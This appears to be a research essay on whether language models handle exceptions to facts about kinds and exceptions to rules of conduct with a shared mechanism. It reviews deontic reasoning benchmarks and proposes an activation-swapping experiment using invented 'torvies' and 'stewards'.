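A flightless bird is at least relevant to whether "birds fly" is true, and we would have reason to reconsider the claim if most birds turned out not to fly. But no number of speeding drivers is evidence against the speed limit. Piazza and Sabatini explain that norms, being commands, aren't true or false in the usual sense.

Rules of conduct have violations as well as exceptions. An ambulance on an emergency call may be an exception to the speed limit, but a commuter who speeds because they are late for work is violating it. A penguin is an exception to the generalization that birds fly, but it isn't violating a rule by staying on the ground.

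This difference affects how a model could learn the two kinds of default. Thomason (2012), in a review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, points out that legislators can draft the defaults in a set of regulations, but individuals have to learn theirs. He doubts that anyone has a good account of what distinguishes evidence against a default from a mere exception. A model that learned about speed limits the way it learned about birds might treat widespread speeding as evidence that there was no limit.

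People with the right authority can also create exceptions to rules of conduct. A shop's owner can waive the rule about opened kettles for one customer, and the waiver takes effect because the owner grants it. No one has this power over facts about kinds, such as whether penguins fly. A model has to treat a prompt's statement that an invented bird flies as information, but when a prompt contains a waiver of a rule, the model also has to determine whether the person who granted it had the authority.

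Exceptions can also differ in what follows from them. "Penguins do not fly" reverses the answer to whether penguins fly. "Junior members need not pay" removes a duty, but a junior member may still pay. Some exceptions to rules do impose the opposite duty, as when you ought not to return a borrowed weapon. A mechanism that only turned "yes" into "no" might therefore treat an exemption as a prohibition.

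Facts and obligations also differ when conflicts are left unresolved. It would be a mistake to believe both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he wasn't, but someone who has made two incompatible promises may really have two incompatible obligations. According to Thomason, Horty derives obligations from defaults in two ways, which roughly match credulous and sceptical reasoning. Only the credulous one allows such conflicts, but Horty considers both workable. Piazza and Sabatini prefer credulous reasoning for norms because a sceptic would discard too many obligations.

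Nair and Horty leave open how reasons for belief are related to reasons for action. A reason to believe that Tweety flies might be a reason to act, by drawing that conclusion, or a reason to keep a promise might be a reason to believe that you ought to keep it. Or the two kinds might be distinct but obey similar principles. Nair and Horty also think that probability is less suited to norms than to beliefs. This matters for language models, which could treat "birds fly" partly as an estimate of how many birds fly. A model couldn't learn whether it ought to keep a promise from an estimate of how many people keep theirs.

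Even if the two kinds of reasoning had the same logical form, they could rely on different mechanisms. An abacus and a pocket calculator both add, but their parts aren't interchangeable.

### Checking whether someone broke a rule

Psychologists have used the Wason selection task to compare how people reason about facts and about norms. In the standard version, people see four cards showing 7, 8, D and d. The rule is that if a card has an odd number on one side, it has an uppercase letter on the other. The correct answer is to check the rule by turning over the 7, which might have a lowercase letter on the back, and the d, which might have an odd number. Fewer than one person in ten gives this answer.

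People do much better when the task is to check whether someone has broken a rule. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (Furbach and Schon, 2014) cites a result in which 75 percent of people answered correctly when the rule was that nobody under 21 may drink beer. The correct answer is to check the person under 21 and the person drinking beer.

Furbach and Schon also describe a patient, R.M., whose brain damage seems to have affected reasoning about one kind of norm more than another. R.M. scored about 70 percent on problems about safety precautions, similar to other people, but 31 points lower on problems about social exchange, where someone takes a benefit without meeting its conditions. Both kinds of problem involve rules about what people must do. R.M. is one patient with damage in several brain areas, but the case is a reason to doubt that people always use the same mechanism for problems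 with the same logical form.

The factual and normative versions of the task may differ in form. Suppose every nurse who touches blood does in fact wear gloves. Then we can conclude that a nurse without gloves hasn't touched blood. If gloves are only required, we can't conclude this, because she may be breaking the rule. When Furbach and Schon wrote a card rule as a norm, they could not derive from it a reason to turn over the card that might reveal this kind of violation. They had to add a second norm in the opposite direction.

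### Do language models do better with "must"?

Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the task to nine models whose weights are publicly available. They wrote 160 problems, half with descriptive rules about cards and half with deontic rules, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". A model had to choose exactly the right two cards out of four. Every model did better on the deontic rules with every type of prompt, by between 5 and 45 percentage points. (The paper's text gives 41.2 as the largest gain, but the results for Qwen3-14B include one of 45.) These are some of the scores for prompts without solved examples, in percent:

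| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 52.5 | 45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 | 5 |

Picking two cards at random would be right 17 percent of the time, so Gemma 3 4B's small gain means little. For the stronger models, the gap is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but it may not come from the difference between facts and norms.

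Abe and colleagues deliberately used descriptive rules that connect unrelated things, such as multiples of 3 and musical instruments. Some of their deontic rules are also rather arbitrary, but they concern familiar people and actions. A fairer comparison would include factual rules that make sense, such as "if it has rained, the pavement is wet". Without these, we can't tell whether the models benefited from the word "must" or from more natural content.

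The descriptive problems may also be ambiguous. In the one prompt that Abe and colleagues print, the rule is that if a symbol is a spiral, the opposite side is a primary colour. One of the cards shows a triangle. The prompt doesn't say that every card has a symbol on one side and a colour on the other, so the triangle card could have a spiral on its back, which would break the rule. A careful reader might therefore turn it over and be marked wrong.

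The mistakes of gpt-oss-120B partly fit this explanation. In descriptive problems without negation, it turned over the card corresponding to the triangle, which doesn't meet the rule's condition, 40 percent of the time. It never turned over the corresponding card when the second half of the rule contained "not", where the same reasoning gives no grounds for doing so. When only the first half contained "not", the reasoning does give grounds, but the model turned that card over just 5 percent of the time. In problems with two negations, the reasoning makes a different extra card worth turning, and the model chose it 45 percent of the time. Problems with no negation and problems with two each make up a quarter of the descriptive problems, so these extra choices could account for about 21 of the 30 points between the model's two scores.

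More importantly, the task tests whether models can look for violations, and none of its rules has an exception. Abe and colleagues also left out rules that grant permission, such as "if the lamp is on, the visitor is allowed to enter", because nobody can violate them, so there would be no card to turn over. Many exceptions to rules of conduct are permissions of this kind. A model could be excellent at identifying nurses who break a rule to wear gloves and still mishandle an exemption for nurses who are allergic to gloves.

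### A closer match between facts and norms

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning about norms with a better-matched alternative, reasoning about knowledge. "Must" and "may" correspond to "certain" and "possible". If you must do something, you may do it, and if something is certain, it is possible. The paper uses one-step inferences like these and syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. For example, if all first-year students must submit assignments and Mia needn't, Mia isn't a first-year student.

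They tested five models from 2024. GPT-4o had the best overall scores on norms, shown here in percent:

| Task and prompt | Norms | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| One-step inferences, no solved examples | 84.2 | 93.8 |
| One-step inferences, solved examples | 97.0 | 92.3 |
| Syllogisms, no solved examples | 78.3 | 62.9 |
| Syllogisms, solved examples | 92.3 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o did better on norms in three rows and worse in the first. Across the models, neither subject was consistently easier, so Abe and colleagues' result doesn't generalise to every kind of reasoning about norms.

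The first two rows aren't perfectly matched, because the normative set contains three extra patterns, all involving "or". One is the inference from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie". This inference is valid in standard deontic logic, but the answer key marks it invalid, in line with ordinary intuition. Models tended to label it valid.

Wording also accounts for some of the errors. GPT-4o denied that "you can choose to take care of your health" follows from "you must take care of your health". The phrase "can choose to" counts as a permission in the answer key, but it can just as naturally mean that you are free not to.

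Content also affected accuracy. Without solved examples, GPT-4o got 94 percent of the one-step normative inferences right when they agreed with common sense, 87 percent when they used made-up words and 72 percent when they contradicted common sense, as in "it is not obligatory to care for your children". Ordinary policies and facts about birds differ in how familiar and plausible they are, so a direct comparison couldn't separate these effects from any difference between facts and norms.

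### The influence of the word "must"

A single word can change whether a model treats a statement as a norm. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) added words such as "must" and "ought to" to everyday sentences that don't express obligations. The share that GPT-4o classified as deontic rose from 2 to 98 percent. It was also 98 percent with negated forms such as "must not". On a scale of obligation from 0 to 5, the added words raised the average human rating from 1.9 to 3.3 and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9.

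Part of this effect may come from correct answers. A sentence that contains "must" often does state an obligation, even an unreasonable one, and in the main prompt Park and colleagues asked only whether the sentence was deontic. When they asked instead whether the sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o almost always answered no for the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. The added words still affected some other models' answers.

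Another test by Park and colleagues comes closer to exceptions. They wrote 110 scenarios in which someone has an obligation but cannot fulfil it, and asked whether the person still had to comply. Adding words such as "must" changed the answers only slightly and in no consistent direction. A word that strongly affects whether a model recognises a rule may therefore have little effect on whether it makes an exception. A study of the model's activations would have to separate these two judgments, because both are likely to change when a researcher replaces a fact with a rule.

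### What would a direct test look like?

None of these comparisons can settle whether the mechanism is shared, because two separate mechanisms could be equally accurate, and a shared one could be more accurate with familiar material. Fine-tuning hasn't settled it so far either. DiSorbo and colleagues found that training on one policy improved a model's decisions about others, but all the policies were rules of conduct.

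No published experiment seems to have changed a model's representation of an exception to a fact about a kind and checked whether the change carries over to a rule. The closest causal study, *The Culture Within* (2026), gave models norms that contradicted what they had learned about a country. Blocking attention to the norm from every position after the user's message raised the share of answers that went against it from 18 to 58 percent in a Llama model and from 14 to 67 percent in a Gemma model, about the same levels as when the prompt didn't mention the norm. The norm influenced the answer mostly through a narrow band of middle layers, and true norms took effect at the same layers as false ones. That suggests where to look for the effect of a stated rule, but the study didn't compare rules with facts about kinds.

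A direct test could use distributed alignment search, the method that Rodriguez and his co-authors used to swap part of an activation between two prompts. The researcher would first apply it to invented kinds:

*Torvies dax at dawn. Crested torvies are an exception. Pim is a crested torvy. Does Pim dax at dawn?*

The right answer is no. If Pim is a striped torvy, the exception doesn't apply and the answer is yes. Half the prompts would make striped torvies the exception, so neither word alone would predict the answer. Half the prompts would also start from a negative default, "torvies do not dax at dawn", so that an exception makes the answer yes.

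Let D be 1 if the default's answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let E be 1 if the exception applies and 0 if it doesn't. Then

answer = D ⊕ E

where ⊕ gives 1 (yes) if exactly one of the two is 1, and 0 (no) otherwise. The search would look for a subspace that carries E. The researcher would swap this part of the activation at the end of the sentence about Pim, the first point at which the model can tell whether the exception applies.

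Using both kinds of default makes it possible to rule out two simpler explanations. Suppose that the base prompt has a positive default and an exception that doesn't apply, so the answer is yes. The answer after the swap depends on the source prompt and on what the subspace carries:

| Source prompt | Subspace carries E | Subspace carries D | Subspace carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive default, exception applies | No | Yes | No |
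| Negative default, exception applies | No | No | Yes |
| Negative default, exception doesn't apply | Yes | No | No |

Only a subspace that represents whether an exception applies produces the pattern no, no, yes. In these prompts, the word "not" appears only in negative defaults, so a subspace that just detected "not" would match the middle column.

The researcher would then use the same subspace on policies written in the same form:

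*Stewards must dax at dawn. Senior stewards are an exception. Pim is a junior steward. Must Pim dax at dawn?*

The model should answer yes. If it has a shared representation of exceptions, it should change its answer to say that Pim needn't dax when the researcher swaps in the relevant part of the activation from a prompt about an exceptional torvy. Made-up actions such as daxing also reduce the influence of common sense that Ozeki and colleagues found.

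### Controls for wording and side effects

The torvy and steward prompts share the phrase "are an exception", so a swap could work by transferring the model's response to that phrase. The policies would therefore also need to state exceptions in other ways, such as "unless" and "this does not apply to". To control for the word "must", some policies would use "the rules require" instead, and some factual prompts would use "must" for a physical need, as in "torvies must dax at dawn to stay warm".

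*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) provides a precedent for testing transfer. Researchers learned interventions on grammar in one language and applied them in others, where the effects were significantly stronger than in both control conditions. When they measured the effects on a different set of grammatically correct answer words, the pattern was similar but mostly not statistically significant. Transfer that depends on familiar words would be weak evidence for a shared mechanism, so the proposed test should also vary its answer words.

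That study also compared each effect with the effect in the language used for training. A similar ratio would work here:

transfer = (K − R) / (P − R)

K is the score on policies when the subspace is learned from kinds, P is the score when it is learned from other policies, and R is the score for a random swap. A transfer of 0 would mean that the subspace learned from kinds did no better than the random swap, and 1 would mean that it did as well as the one learned from policies. With scores of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.50, for example, the transfer would be 0.75. If P were close to R, the ratio would mean little, because the method wouldn't have found a representation of exceptions in policies.

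The random swap matters because any large change to a model's activations can alter its answers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compared its interventions with random changes of the same size, which had much less effect. It also checked answers that shouldn't have changed, and on Llama 3.1 8B the most effective method made 21 percent of them wrong.

The researcher should also try removing the subspace. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets three conditions for a feature thought to represent a grammatical violation. Within the same layer, removing the feature must affect ungrammatical sentences, leave grammatical ones stable, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. For exceptions, removing the subspace should make the model apply the default to crested torvies but leave its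 answers about striped torvies unchanged. If torvies also have feps, the model should still answer that crested torvies have them.

A final control would use a prompt with no default, such as "Pim daxes at dawn. Does Pim dax at dawn?" If swapping in an exception changed this answer from yes to no, the subspace would be reversing answers in general. This is plausible because Yoon and colleagues found that "not" shifts activations in a similar direction across different questions.

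### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The subspace learned from kinds works on new kinds and on policies, and passes the controls | Facts and rules share at least one component for applying a stated exception |
| It works on new kinds but not on policies, and a separate search succeeds on policies | The model represents the two kinds of exception separately, or in different formats |
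| It works on policies only when they share wording with the kinds | The subspace carries a response to particular phrases |
| It works on both but also reverses plain statements | The subspace carries general negation |
| It doesn't work even on new kinds | No conclusion, because the search may have missed the representation |

The researcher should also learn a subspace from policies and test it on kinds. Transfer in only one direction could mean that one subspace contains extra information, such as whether someone has a duty. The model should answer without writing out its reasoning, because a written step such as "so the exception applies" could affect the answer without going through the subspace.

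After a successful swap, the researcher could also ask whether Pim *may* dax at dawn, to test one way in which rules of conduct differ from facts. The answer should still be yes, because an exempt steward is free to dax anyway. If the model now answered that Pim must not dax, the swap would have reversed the conclusion, as it should for a flightless bird, instead of only removing Pim's duty.

The second question is whether a subspace learned from kinds also works for exceptions that depend on authority. A policy prompt could replace "senior stewards are an exception" with "the head steward excuses Pim", or with "Pim's friend excuses Pim", which should have no effect. If the subspace carried the result of the head steward's waiver, even though invented birds have no waivers, this would suggest that the model first determines whether a waiver is valid and then uses the same component as for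 other exceptions. If the subspace worked only for exceptions based on group membership, the shared component would be much narrower and would leave out much of what makes OpenAI's Model Spec complicated.

All these prompts state the rule and its exception, but a model can also learn the rules in a behavioural specification during training, as it learns about penguins. To test this, the researcher could train a model on documents describing torvies and on a separate handbook for stewards, then ask about Pim without repeating either in the prompt. A subspace that worked for stated exceptions might fail here, because the model could have stored the answer about senior stewards directly and would then not need to apply an exception when asked.
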